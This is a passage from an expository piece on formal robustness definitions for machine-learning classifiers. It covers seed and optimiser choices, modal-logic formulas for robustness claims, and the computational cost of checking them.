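The theorem does not apply to discrete choices that no chain of small changes connects. Suppose a team can use either of two learning algorithms, and small changes in settings never lead from one to the other. Every setting of one algorithm could then reach 90% while no setting of the other does, and "at least 90%" would still be robust wherever it holds. This exception is uninformative for random seeds, because seed 42 is no closer to seed 43 than to seed 7,000. If each seed is similar only to itself,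 every accuracy is robust to the seed by definition. If all seeds are similar to each other, the theorem applies, and no accuracy level between the worst and best of Jordan's 60,000 runs is robust.

Choices that look discrete, such as the choice of optimiser, can also be connected by small changes. Adam divides the step for each weight by √v + c, where v measures how large that weight's recent gradients were and c is the constant that Cooper and colleagues tuned. If c is enormous and the learning rate is raised to match, the divisor is nearly the same for all weights, and Adam takes nearly the same steps as SGD with momentum. Cooper and colleagues searched values of c from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², where the two optimisers performed about equally well. Small changes in c and the learning rate can therefore lead from ordinary Adam to something close to SGD with momentum.

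### Degrees and computable checks

These logics mainly add a way to write down which changes a claim covers and in what order. With one box for seeds and another for inputs, "some seed gives a classifier whose label is robust here" is ◇(seed) □(input) φ, and "every seed does" is □(seed) □(input) φ. Le and Cao in effect complain that papers on certified robustness support the first formula and present it as the second. The logics also make it possible to prove theorems about all definitions of a certain kind at once, such as Hornischer's main theorem. Pichler and Tagliaferri give a complete set of axioms, from which one can derive every formula that is true in all their models. Those models include every possible choice of open sets, but nobody has yet shown that the axioms are also complete for the ordinary distance between images.

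A box formula is either true or false, so it loses information that the numerical definitions keep. If □φ is false at ε = 0.5, a team can't tell from the formula whether the classifier fails at 0.49 or at 0.01. Kawamoto's formulas can include an accuracy level, but each is still either true or false for a chosen ε. Hornischer leaves open whether a graded version, such as one that measures the largest safe ε at each state, would avoid his impossibility result. Pichler and Tagliaferri plan to add a measure of how robust a classification is.

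The formulas are harder to check than to write. A team can check a formula about accuracy on one test set in time proportional to the number of cases. Kawamoto notes that putting K in front of the formula extends the check to every similar test set, which is impractical unless there are only a few. Pichler and Tagliaferri have not yet worked out how much computation their logic needs. Changes to the modelling process are sometimes easier to check, because a short list of options makes a small model. The earlier multiverse example has only nine states, so a team can check any box formula about accuracy by building and testing nine classifiers. No list of runs can cover every value of a continuous hyperparameter, so the team would also need a reason to believe that accuracy doesn't drop between the settings it tried.
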